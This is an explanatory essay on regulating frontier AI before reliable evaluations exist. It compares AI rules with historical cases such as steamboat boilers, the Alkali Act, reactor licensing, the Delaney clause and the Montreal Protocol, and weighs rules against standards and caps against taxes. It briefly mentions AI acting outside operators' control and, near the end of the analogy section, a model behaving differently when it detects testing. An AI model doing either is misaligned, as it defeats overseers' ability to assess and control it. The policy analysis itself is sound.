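# Governing AI risk without mature technical tools: which legal levers work, and where they still need measurement

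## What does it mean to say that AI rules depend on technical tools?

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and practices that societies use to decide how people may build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it deals with familiar harms, such as biased hiring software or leaks of personal data. A newer part deals with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and with the large-scale damage those models might do, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting outside their operators' control. Governments have several levers, meaning legal powers or rules that can change what developers and users do. They can make companies pay for harm, license them, compel them to hand over information, ban particular uses, restrict chip exports, cap the computing used to build a model, or order a pause. People disagree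 about whether these levers can do much good today, because nobody has a dependable way to measure how dangerous a given model is.

A few technical terms recur in that dispute. A model begins with a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). An evaluation is a test meant to show what a model can do or tends to do, which is much harder to establish than its training compute. Testers might ask questions that a trained virologist would find hard, or try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming. A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop a model from causing harm or people from misusing it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

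### The dependency claim

The dependency claim holds that AI rules cannot work until reliable evaluations and safeguards exist. This is too strong if taken literally, since governments have already passed AI rules, and a company can file a report or meet a deadline without any science of AI safety. The claim is more serious when applied to what the rules achieve. A safety rule has to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, specify what developers must do about the dangerous ones, and let officials check whether they did it. Without a test that can tell dangerous models from harmless ones, the rule will burden some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, and nobody will know in what proportion. Firms will face compliance costs immediately, with small firms hit hardest, while the benefits remain a guess. Worse, a certificate based on a bad test may lead people to trust a model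 they should have avoided.

Legal texts provide some of the best evidence that AI rules depend on technical tools. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared AI rules from the EU, the US and China with what researchers could do at the time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and evaluate the model with protocols that reflect the state of the art. The threshold is simple to apply, but Reuel and colleagues found no clarity on how to evaluate a model comprehensively and reliably, and for many kinds of risk no evaluation existed at all. A developer can presumably comply by running the best tests available, even if they are too poor to measure the risk.

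American and Chinese rules had similar gaps. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of certain large models to tell the federal government about planned training runs. Companies could do this, but the government had no way to verify whether a large model was being trained, so it relied on them to report honestly. China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms required providers to stop the spread of "negative information", but the available methods for keeping a model to chosen values were imperfect, and users could get around them.

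In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) set out a research agenda to address this complaint. They separate assessment, the ability to evaluate AI systems and their effects, from verification, the ability to confirm what someone claims about a system. A regulator could have excellent tests and still be unable to tell whether the model in service is the one it tested. They describe assessment as "more an art than a science" for some targets, especially general-purpose models. They also acknowledge that many governance problems may need mainly non-technical solutions, and they call for more research to support regulation without asking governments to wait for it.

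### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the sceptical case its fullest legal treatment. It assesses whether four popular proposals are technically and institutionally feasible. A proposal is technically feasible if experts agree on the engineering solutions it needs. It can fall short technically because the technology does not exist, because experts interpret a goal such as fairness in incompatible ways, or because the available methods sacrifice some other value. A proposal is institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to write and administer the rules. That capacity seemed limited in the US, where fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went into government in 2022.

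Disclosure, a duty to give information to the public, looks most feasible. Officials need little expertise to start, since they can require companies to collect and disclose everything "material". Producing this information is harder, because developers may be unable to foresee a project's risks, and researchers have no agreed measure of how well anyone can explain a model's outputs. Someone also has to check what companies disclose. Guha and colleagues cite American nutrition labels as an example. Federal agencies had given up random sampling, and in 1994 Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

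Under registration, developers report to the government instead, and an official must first decide which models have to be registered. A criterion based on dangerous capabilities is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk, and because models can gain abilities after registration through further training, better prompts or added software tools. A criterion based on size is objective, but it becomes outdated as smaller models improve. The number of models is another difficulty (the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 120,000 when they wrote), and officials may not enforce the rules. In one sample of clinical trials, which sponsors must register in a federal database, almost 55 percent broke the reporting rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone.

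Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. It has the same problems as registration, and it also needs criteria, fixed in advance, for granting and revoking approval. Crash tests work for cars because engineers know what crashes look like, but a general-purpose model has no single task, so it has no equivalent standard test. Developers also update their models often, and someone has to decide when an update is large enough to require a new licence. As a counterexample, Guha and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024. Those devices have a defined medical purpose, which suggests that regulators can handle AI reasonably well once they know what it is for.

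Auditing needs a standard to audit against. New York City's law on bias audits for hiring software at first lacked a detailed one, and the city twice delayed enforcement amid requests for clarification. Good standards take a long time to develop. American agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but ten-finger collection at all visa posts and US airports did not begin until 2008. Even with training and a written code, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time over whether to cite a major violation. Randomised trials in environmental auditing also found that auditors told the truth more often when the government paid them than when the company under audit did.

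At least half of these obstacles have nothing to do with the science of AI. Understaffed agencies, conflicts of interest and officials who will not impose fines would remain problems even with perfect evaluations. So this evidence only partly supports the claim that AI rules depend on technical tools. The rest of it points to weak institutions, which waiting for better tests will not fix. Guha and colleagues warn against rushing into heavy regulation, but they also recommend measures that could start early, such as the reporting of harmful incidents and public oversight of private auditors.

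These three works date from 2024 and 2025, and evaluation has advanced since then. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe substantial progress in many areas and observe that this progress has revealed many of the remaining problems. They still find no stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the speed of technical change, and note that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models.

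The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Baidu, Tencent and the University of Cambridge, assessed the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries were better prepared in laws and institutions than in technical evaluation or verification. The assessment covers what countries have publicly set up and provides little evidence of how good any particular test is. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This counts against the claim that AI rules depend on technical tools, because incident reporting requires no theory of what makes a model dangerous, and a lack of tools therefore does little to justify its absence.

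### The reply

The reply to the claim that AI rules depend on technical tools is that a rule need not measure danger if it can apply to something else. It can cover every company that spends above a set amount on AI development, or it can apply to chips, which are physical objects that companies sell and ship. It can also apply to conduct, such as lying to a regulator or using AI for a forbidden purpose, or to past harm, which a court can examine. Guha and colleagues describe one such design, a 2023 Senate bill that would have required licences of online platforms above certain numbers of users and sales. They also observe that some rules need less agreement than others. To ban police use of facial recognition, lawmakers must agree that its harms outweigh its benefits, but to require disclosure of that use, they need only agree that the public ought to know.

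This reply is strong, but it has limits. Spending is not harmful in itself, so a spending rule protects people only if the developers who spend heavily are the ones who build dangerous models. Waiting for harm is a bad plan if the harm is a pandemic. A rule that avoids measurement at the start may also need it later, because a court examining an injury may have to decide whether the developer could have foreseen it and whether the developer followed good practice. Reuel and colleagues argued in *Position* that judging misconduct under an EU liability proposal then under discussion would require someone able to scrutinise the developer's technical evidence.

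### Five stages at which measurement can return

A rule may need measurement at five stages, from the moment it applies to the moment it ends.

| Stage | What someone must settle | An answer without AI testing | An answer that requires AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which company, model, chip or use comes under the rule | The company spent more than a set sum last year | The model could help a novice make a pathogen |
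| Duty | What the rule requires or forbids | File a safety plan by 1 March | Release only safe models |
| Check | How an authority finds out whether anyone broke the rule | Look for the plan in the files | Repeat the developer's tests |
| Consequence | What follows a breach | A fixed fine for each day of delay | A fine in proportion to the danger |
| End | When the rule stops applying | On a date written into the law | When safeguards are good enough |

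At each stage, there are three possibilities. The rule may need no technical measurement, as with a filing deadline. It may replace the hard measurement with an easier one, called a proxy, as when training compute stands in for danger. A proxy is only as good as its connection to what it represents. Or the rule may only postpone the hard measurement. A two-year moratorium, a formal temporary stop, can begin without any technical measurement, but when it ends the legislature may face the same question it could not answer at the start. People who say that a lever works without evaluations are often thinking only of its trigger.

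### One invented rule, followed to its end

Suppose a legislature bars companies from starting a training run above 10^26 operations without a licence, and allows the regulator to grant licences only for models shown to be safe.

A company can calculate whether it will reach a legal threshold of 10^26 operations before it switches on its chips. A cluster that performs 10^19 useful operations per second would get there in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Capabilities are harder to measure than compute, but every compute threshold loses some accuracy by measuring compute instead. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold, which is reasonable in a survey. That definition would be worse for a regulator as a legal trigger, because it would require an evaluation before anyone knew whether the law applied.

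The duty depends on the missing evaluation. "Safe" has to mean safe against certain harms, to some tolerable level, in the hands of people who may retrain the model or connect it to other software. Better tests would not solve the problem of timing, because the company needs its licence before training, when there is no model to test. The applicant can offer only a forecast, perhaps from a smaller model, or a promise to test during training. The legislature could instead require companies to pass a named list of tests at fixed points during training. That would replace the hard measurement with an easier one, and the rule would work only if the list captured the danger.

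The check involves two separate jobs. Officials must detect large-scale computing to catch an unlicensed run. If they can do this at all, they can do it from information about chips and data centres, without knowing whether the model is dangerous. They must also catch licensed companies whose safety cases were wrong, which requires evaluating the models themselves, and here they face the same problem as at the duty stage.

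A fixed fine for an unlicensed training run is simple to impose, because a court needs to know only how many operations the run used and that the company had no licence. Revoking a licence because a model has turned out to be unsafe is much harder, since the company will contest the finding and the regulator will have to defend its tests in court.

Each licence can expire on a set date, but the rule itself has no natural end date. Making it lapse after five years postpones the hard measurement until lawmakers vote on renewal. If it instead lapses once evaluations become reliable, someone must judge when that has happened, which requires a way to test whether the evaluations are reliable.

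If no test is good enough when the first application arrives, the regulator can either refuse the licence or accept the best evidence the company has. If it keeps refusing, the licensing law becomes a cap at 10^26 operations. Guha and colleagues foresee something like this when they warn that onerous licensing could act as a partial ban. If the regulator accepts the company's evidence, the law becomes a reporting duty. Companies would have to obey the law in either case, so the claim that AI rules depend on technical tools is wrong if it means that the rule cannot bind. The claim is right in that the regulator cannot yet separate safe systems from unsafe ones, which is why the legislature created the licence. Until it can, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and lawmakers have to decide that themselves.

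## Have governments controlled hazards they could not yet measure?

Legislatures have often had to write rules for a dangerous technology before anyone could say how dangerous it was. Five cases are well documented: steamboat boilers, nuclear reactors and food additives in the United States, acid gas in Victorian Britain, and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In each case, lawmakers regulated something they could observe. The results range from a law that achieved almost nothing to a treaty that every country has joined.

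### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats began blowing up in the 1810s, and for two decades nobody could explain why. Many people blamed careless crews. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The Treasury paid for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, whose team blew up test boilers in a quarry. By 1836 the Institute had disproved most of the popular theories and shown that a boiler could burst violently with no sudden rise in pressure. It also sent Congress a draft law. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) recounts that the draft would have required inspectors to pump water into each boiler at three times its normal operating pressure to see whether it held.

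After an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people, the U.S. Congress passed an Act in 1838 that required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months by an inspector appointed by a federal judge. Inspectors had to be "skilled and competent" and have no stake in making engines, but the Act set no test of competence. They certified that a boiler was fit for use, a phrase the Act did not define. The owner paid the inspector five dollars and could shop around for a lenient one. Otherwise, the Act relied on fear of the courts. Negligent crews faced manslaughter charges, and any explosion counted as prima facie evidence of negligence, which a court would accept unless the defence rebutted it. In ten years prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine convictions, but six of the nine defendants had their penalties wholly or partly remitted.

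The 1852 Act was much more specific. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boats needed two safety valves, one of them locked away from the crew. Inspectors now received salaries and issued licenses to engineers and pilots, and a national board of supervising inspectors could add its own rules. None of this measured the probability that a boiler would burst. The pressure test showed only that the boiler had held, with some margin, on the day of inspection.

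In 1857 the Treasury reported 315 deaths on the western rivers in the five years since the Act, compared with 1,571 in the five years before it. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the earlier figure is halved, deaths fell by about 60 percent.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an unpublished draft, corrected the newspaper figures with shipping directories and divided them by traffic. Simple averages of their yearly rates, per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew, look like this:

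| Period | Explosions | Deaths from explosions |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37, before the first Act | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1839–43, after the first Act | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–52, before the second Act took effect | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–57, after the second Act | 2.4 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 2.2 | 42 |

The explosion rate more than halved after the 1838 Act, but it had been falling since the 1820s. After adjusting for that trend and for the age and crowding of the fleet, Langlois and colleagues found no detectable effect from the 1838 Act and a large one from the 1852 Act. They projected that without the second Act the rate in 1853 would have been 9.5 explosions per billion miles, when it was actually 2.2. For 1860 the projected rate was 3.7 and the actual rate 2.2, so the law seems partly to have brought forward an improvement that was already under way. The estimate rests on 36 yearly figures, and other things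 changed at about the same time. A new pump kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat stood at the dock, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research did more for safety than federal rules.

France may be a better example of regulating boilers before the science was ready than the United States, where the science was ready two years before the first Act. The French rules dated from 1823, before the Philadelphia experiments, and were technically more advanced than the American law of 1852. Mashaw credits most of the American improvement to administration, specifically to permanent inspectors who could withhold a licence and write new rules as they learned.

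### Acid gas from alkali works

British alkali works turned salt into soda and gave off hydrogen chloride, a gas that forms hydrochloric acid with water. By the 1850s they were releasing about 115,000 tons of the gas a year, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. Landowners whose woods were dying rarely won in court, because they could not prove which works had caused the damage, or even that acid gas had caused it. The Alkali Act of 1863 made that proof unnecessary by requiring every works to condense at least 95 percent of the gas.

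The 95 percent limit was based on what existing equipment could do at a price the trade would accept, not on any study of how much acid a tree could stand. A manufacturer named William Gossage had invented a tower in 1836 that condensed the gas almost completely. *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862–1890* (Hawes, 1995) describes how manufacturers agreed on the limit with Lord Derby, the leading landowner in the campaign.

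Parliament gave no instructions for checking compliance. Robert Angus Smith, the first inspector, had four sub-inspectors for the whole country and had to invent procedures good enough to use as evidence in court. Inspectors visited each works only now and then, and some works released gas between visits, so Alfred Fletcher, one of the sub-inspectors, built a sealed device that sat in the flue and sampled the air for days at a time. Grace's Guide's *Alfred Evans Fletcher* records that he also built an anemometer to measure the flow in a flue. This was useful for checking a percentage limit, which requires comparing the gas a works produces with the gas that escapes, because the amount escaping depends on both concentration and flow. In 1874 Parliament switched to a limit on concentration alone, a little under half a gram of acid per cubic metre of escaping air. That was easier to check, though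 in principle a works could meet it by mixing in more air.

The first Act was due to last only five years, and by the time Parliament had to decide on its future, measurements were available. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister Stephen Cave told the Commons in June 1868 that up to 50 percent of the gas had escaped from some works before the Act. Manufacturers had doubted that they could get below 10 percent. The legal limit was 5 percent, and the average for the previous year was 0.88 percent. Cave was comparing the worst works with a later average, and he was trying to get a bill passed, but the average was still far below the limit.

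Hawes describes a less successful case in the town of St Helens. Manufacturers there poured much of the condensed acid into a brook, where it mixed with drainage from heaps of alkali waste and produced hydrogen sulphide. People could smell it up to eight miles away. The inspectors failed to control the gas through the 1870s and 1880s, and the condensation rule had helped make the problem worse.

### Reactors before anyone could calculate the odds

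The United States licensed civil nuclear reactors for the better part of two decades without an accepted estimate of how likely a serious accident was. Until the late 1960s engineers lacked both usable data and an agreed method, according to the historical note *Reactor Safety Study*, from the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors today). Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, used what engineers call deterministic rules. Officials imagined a particular emergency, assumed that it would happen, and required a design that could survive it with room to spare. Reactor fuel stays hot after a shutdown, for example, so a plant needed backup supplies of water, pumps and emergency power, as E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* explains. An applicant had to show that the design met the rules, without ever showing whether a meltdown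 was a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million event. (Congress dealt with compensation separately, in the Price-Anderson Act.)

The method protects against the accidents that officials have thought of, but later research found others. It also offers no way to tell which backup is worth its cost, and one regulator complained of piling "one safety system on the back of another".

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the odds of a serious reactor accident. He proposed to trace chains of component failures and combine their probabilities. If each of two pumps fails once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in ten thousand attempts. If one fire can disable both pumps, the true probability is much higher, and such calculations tend to go wrong in cases like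 this. Stephen Hanauer, a Commission adviser, was persuaded but uneasy. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes him asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The study drew severe criticism when it appeared in 1975, and the NRC disavowed the executive summary. In 1979 an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and NRC historians note that both played a part in the accident. Regulators slowly returned to the method. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using it more widely alongside the older deterministic rules, as *The evolution of the U.S. nuclear regulatory process* describes. Many of those rules remain because the NRC cannot replace them quickly.

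It is hard to judge from the accident record whether the early rules worked. Three Mile Island caused no detectable deaths among the public, which is encouraging. But if there were one serious accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, a fleet of 100 reactors would average a century between accidents. Even at a somewhat higher rate, the fleet would probably go twenty years without one, so such a record would have given regulators little evidence about whether their rules were strict enough.

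### A zero limit that kept moving

In 1958 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that induces cancer in people or animals. Merrill points out in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* that this provision, the Delaney clause, seems to apply regardless of the additive's benefits or the size of the risk. Toxicologists could show that a large dose gave rats tumours but could not reliably estimate what a trace would do to a person, and the clause made that estimate irrelevant. Enforcement was also simple, because manufacturers needed the FDA's approval, which it could refuse or withdraw.

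In practice, a limit of zero means less than the instruments can detect. Merrill reports that the smallest detectable amount was 50 parts per million in 1958, and that twenty years later chemists could detect parts per trillion, an improvement of up to 50 million times. This made the rule far stricter without any change to the law's wording. The better tests found more traces but did not show whether they were harmful.

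The problem became public in March 1977, when the FDA announced that it had to ban the sweetener saccharin because a Canadian study had found that it caused cancer in rats. *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (Merrill, 1978) describes public incredulity and demands in Congress for a new law. Congress suspended the ban later that year. A related clause allowed carcinogenic drugs for farm animals if they left "no residue" in the meat. The Department of Justice (1995) told the FDA that it could not declare "no residue" when a test detected any, even below the agency's own threshold for significant risk. By then officials could estimate the risk, but the statute barred them from using the estimate. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause, and *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*, an article in the magazine Resources, called the old line between carcinogens and other substances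 scientifically obsolete.

The clause kept some carcinogens out of food, but we don't know how many people would have fallen ill without it. Nobody can work that out from cancer statistics, because cancers take decades to appear and have many causes.

### The ozone layer

In the 1970s scientists began to warn that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, might destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention, signed in March 1985, provided for research and monitoring but contained no controls, as the IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes. That May, a paper in *Nature* reported a large hole in the ozone over Antarctica and attributed it to CFCs. Formal talks on limits began in December 1986 and produced the Montreal Protocol nine months later, according to the chronology in the National Security Archive's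 *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). When diplomats signed it, scientists were still considering other explanations for the hole, and research aircraft were collecting samples over Antarctica that month. Richard Benedick, who negotiated for the United States, recalls that few observers had thought strong controls possible.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to freeze production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by the end of the century. They also had to report their figures each year and restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They could set these limits without knowing how many skin cancers a tonne of each chemical would cause, although they needed a rough estimate of how much ozone each one destroyed relative to the others.

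For about twenty years, the size of the ozone hole gave no sign that the Montreal Protocol was working. The hole grew through the 1990s and set a record in 2006, when it covered an average of 27 million square kilometres at its peak, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so their concentration, which began to fall around 2000, was better evidence. The negotiators had made the treaty easy to tighten, and after a scientific assessment in 1989 found the first cuts inadequate, governments moved to a complete phase-out. The prospect of substitutes helped. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1980 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, patented a process for making the leading alternative.

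### When a rule produces its own measurements

People who defend early regulation often argue that it creates the measurement science it lacks. The best evidence for this is the Alkali Act. Fletcher built his sampler because the Act set a numerical standard and he had to check whether factories met it. The 1852 steamboat board is a smaller example. Its local inspectors investigated every accident and sent in increasingly standardized reports, and in 1858 the board obtained money for experiments, which showed that so-called fire-retardant paints were ineffective. But the basic science of boilers had come from a $1,500 research grant.

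The link between regulation and better measurement is looser for reactors. Rasmussen needed records of how real components failed, and he could get them only because plants were running. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted his study largely to convince the public that accidents were unlikely. The Montreal Protocol made regular use of scientific assessments, but scientists made the discovery that spurred it on before any treaty existed. Chemists would probably have learned to detect parts per trillion without the Delaney clause.

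The 1838 Act produced almost no useful measurement in fourteen years because its inspectors had no number to apply, depended on fees from the people they inspected, and had no superior who collected their findings. A modern law that tells AI developers to evaluate their models adequately, and lets them choose the evaluator, would have similar weaknesses. Judging by the Alkali Act, it would help to give a salaried official a definite figure to apply and access to the premises, though the figure can still be the wrong one, as it was for the people of St Helens.

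### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Five cases are too few to establish a success rate, and writers on regulation tend to remember the successes. Bartrip (1980) criticises historians for this in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* and offers a counterexample. Boilers on land killed many people in Britain, but the state did not set up regular inspection even after inquiries and demands for action. Because the government declined to act, the case is little help in judging whether early rules fail once passed. The failure of the 1838 Act and the later history of the Delaney clause are more useful for that question. None of the five was a temporary stop, like the moratoria on recombinant DNA research or nuclear tests.

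A bigger difficulty for the AI analogy is that, in the clearest successes, safeguards existed before the rules that relied on them. Gossage's condensing tower was 27 years old when Parliament required the results it could achieve. Congress had known about pressure tests for 16 years when it mandated them, and a CFC substitute existed before the Montreal talks opened. In these cases governments lacked a good measure of the risk, but they knew of something that would reduce it. This history therefore counts much more against the claim that AI rules depend on evaluations than against the claim that they depend on safeguards. Frontier models have no equivalent of the condensing tower. Prohibitions are the exception because they don't require an existing safeguard. A manufacturer can always comply with the Delaney clause, for example, by leaving the additive out.

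Whether regulators can learn from accidents also depends on the kind of harm. Steamboat boiler explosions killed some 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848, by one estimate. They gave inspectors a steady supply of evidence, and no single explosion threatened the country. Nobody could confirm from casualty figures that the reactor rules or the Delaney clause worked, because reactor accidents are rare and an individual cancer seldom reveals its cause. AI will probably produce harms of both sorts. A faulty software agent that deletes a company's records does visible, limited damage, as a boiler explosion did. A model that helps someone design a pathogen may leave no trace until the outbreak, and the first outbreak could be far too large to serve as a lesson. Small accidents can teach regulators about large ones only when they share the same causes, as they did with the leaks and operator errors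 at Three Mile Island.

Ozone depletion comes closest to a hazard with only one trial, because governments could not experiment on another atmosphere. But the damage built up over decades, and governments had time to tighten the treaty several times before the century ended. Steamboat engines had settled into a standard design by the late 1830s, so an inspector's experience stayed useful for years, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Some alkali manufacturers released gas when the inspector was away, but Fletcher's sampling did not change how the gas itself behaved. An AI model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

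## Should the law set a fixed line or a general standard when risk cannot be measured?

The 1838 steamboat Act required boilers to be "fit for use", which is a standard, a general duty whose content someone decides case by case. The 1852 Act required them to pass a pressure test, which is a bright-line rule, because a simple fact establishes whether anyone has broken it. Legislators writing AI law face the same choice. When nobody can measure a risk, a standard such as a duty to take reasonable care lets the legislature avoid committing to a number. Someone must later decide what reasonable care required, however, and that person may know no more than the legislature did.

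### How often does the question come up?

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, because the drafters have to do the research first, but standards take more work to use, because each company has to guess what a court will demand and each court has to work it out. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question arises.

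Suppose a rule about testing AI models costs $10 million to write and $10,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $200,000 per case. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about 47 cases. Over ten cases, the rule costs $10.1 million in total and the standard $3 million, but over 500 cases the rule costs $15 million and the standard $101 million.

AI complicates this because rules about it go out of date. If ten developers each release four major models a year, there are 40 cases annually. A rule that lasts one year costs 10.4 million, against 9 million for the standard. If the rule lasts two years, it costs 10.8 million, against 17 million for the standard over the same period. Legislatures seldom need to rewrite a standard, because words like "reasonable care", the basis of negligence law, can stay the same while courts change what they require.

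Mistakes can cost far more than administration. A fixed line will stop some safe conduct and miss some dangerous conduct. Suppose that, among 100 models, it delays 20 harmless ones at a loss of 2 million dollars each and lets through one dangerous model with expected damage of 500 million. Those errors cost 540 million, while the fixed line saves only 10 million in administration compared with a standard. If a standard would have stopped the dangerous model, it is a much better choice. But a court applying a standard needs evidence about the model, just as the drafters of a fixed line do. If no good test exists, the court may make equally large errors, and companies will find them harder to predict.

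Kaplow separates the question of how detailed a law should be from the choice between a rule and a standard. Drafters can add exceptions to a crude rule, so its crudeness is not a fair argument for standards in general. Standards have a clearer advantage when knowledge improves between the drafting and the judgment. That happens with frequent, limited harms, where later courts can learn from early cases. It helps little with a catastrophe, because the judgment comes after the damage. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to comply if they can easily find out what the law requires before they act, which favours rules.

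However, a company that knows exactly where a line lies can stay just below it. Toner and Fist (2023), summarising a series of expert workshops in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, cite the American rule that banks must report transactions above 10,000 dollars. Many people responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expect AI developers to find similarly creative ways to count their training compute if strict duties depend on it.

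### Should the government fix a price or a quantity?

A legislature that wants a numerical rule must choose whether to limit how much of an activity people carry out or to charge for each unit and let them choose the amount. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out when each is better.

A regulator that wants a factory to cut pollution can order it to remove ten tonnes or charge it for every tonne that escapes. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the two methods give the same result. It can find the amount at which the cost of removing one more tonne equals the benefit, then either order that amount or set the charge at that cost. The methods differ when the regulator is unsure of the factory's costs. An order fixes the amount removed but leaves the cost uncertain. Under a charge, the factory removes pollution until removing another tonne would cost more than the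 charge, so the regulator knows the cost of the last tonne but not how many tonnes will be removed.

Economists call the cost of one more unit the marginal cost and its benefit the marginal benefit. Let $C''$ be the slope of marginal cost, which is positive if each further tonne is harder to remove. Let $B''$ be the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative if each further tonne is worth less than the last. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. The advantage of a price over a quantity is then approximately

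$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2(C'')^2}\,(B'' + C'')$$

The price is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the quantity is better if marginal benefit is steeper. Say the regulator expects the two to meet at ten tonnes and 20 dollars per tonne. Marginal cost rises by 1 dollar with each tonne, marginal benefit falls by 4 dollars, and the true marginal cost is 2 dollars higher or lower than expected. With a charge of 20 dollars, the factory removes eight or twelve tonnes, and society ends up 6 dollars worse off than if the regulator had ordered it to remove ten. With the slopes swapped, the charge is better, but by only about 38 cents. Weitzman similarly concluded from the formula that prices can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than quantities can, so cautious planners will often prefer quantities.

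For AI, the quantity might be the training compute that a country allows, and the price might be a tax on each operation. Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in Weitzman's formula, because it hurts both methods equally. Not knowing how dangerous AI is therefore gives no reason in itself to prefer a cap to a tax. The exception is when the costs and benefits of regulation rise together. This may be true of AI, since the most valuable training runs may also be the most dangerous, as both qualities depend on what the model can do. Developers would then pay the tax and go ahead with the runs that a regulator most wants to prevent, which favours a cap.

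The case for a cap is also stronger when harm rises steeply past some point, at least if the regulator knows roughly where that point is. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. It is better to order that number directly than to offer a price for planes and hope that the right number is supplied.

The argument changes if nobody knows how much computing would trigger a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars will happen once computing passes some level between 10 and 20 units, with every level equally likely. Each extra unit in that range adds ten percentage points to the risk, or 100 billion dollars in expected harm. Because expected harm rises at a constant rate within the range, the formula favours a tax there. At 10 units, however, the expected harm from each extra unit jumps from zero to 100 billion dollars, so the argument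 for a cap is strongest at the highest level people have already reached safely. This calculation values a one-in-ten chance of losing a trillion dollars at 100 billion. People who would pay more than that to avoid the risk, as most probably would if the loss included their lives, have a further reason to want a cap.

Neither method removes the need to estimate the harm. Weitzman stressed that choosing the right quantity takes the same information as choosing the right price. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, doubt that anyone has this information for frontier AI. They argue that analysts cannot even list all the events that need a probability. Analysts of a new drug, by contrast, know what liver damage is, even if they do not know how often the drug will cause it.

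A proposed remedy is to have one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, the underwriters' estimates would give a regulator a starting point for setting a cap or a tax, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check them against.

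*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the comparison of prices and quantities to risks that cross borders, where several jurisdictions affect one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each does best to choose between a price and a quantity by comparing the slopes of its own marginal cost and benefit. This result does not establish that each will be strict enough, and a country that counts only its own benefits will presumably do too little for its neighbours.

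### What if the regulator can specify neither the method nor the result?

Regulators can sometimes avoid measuring harm by requiring a particular method. They can hardly measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but they can check whether the mine has installed the required pollution controls. With frontier AI, regulators often can't do this either, because nobody knows which methods would be enough.

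*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how governments that cannot measure a risk require firms to analyse their own hazards, write a plan for dealing with them and keep records. In many cases the firm must also follow its plan. Coglianese and Lazer think this approach is most useful when results are hard to measure and firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescribed method to suit them all. Frontier AI fits that description well.

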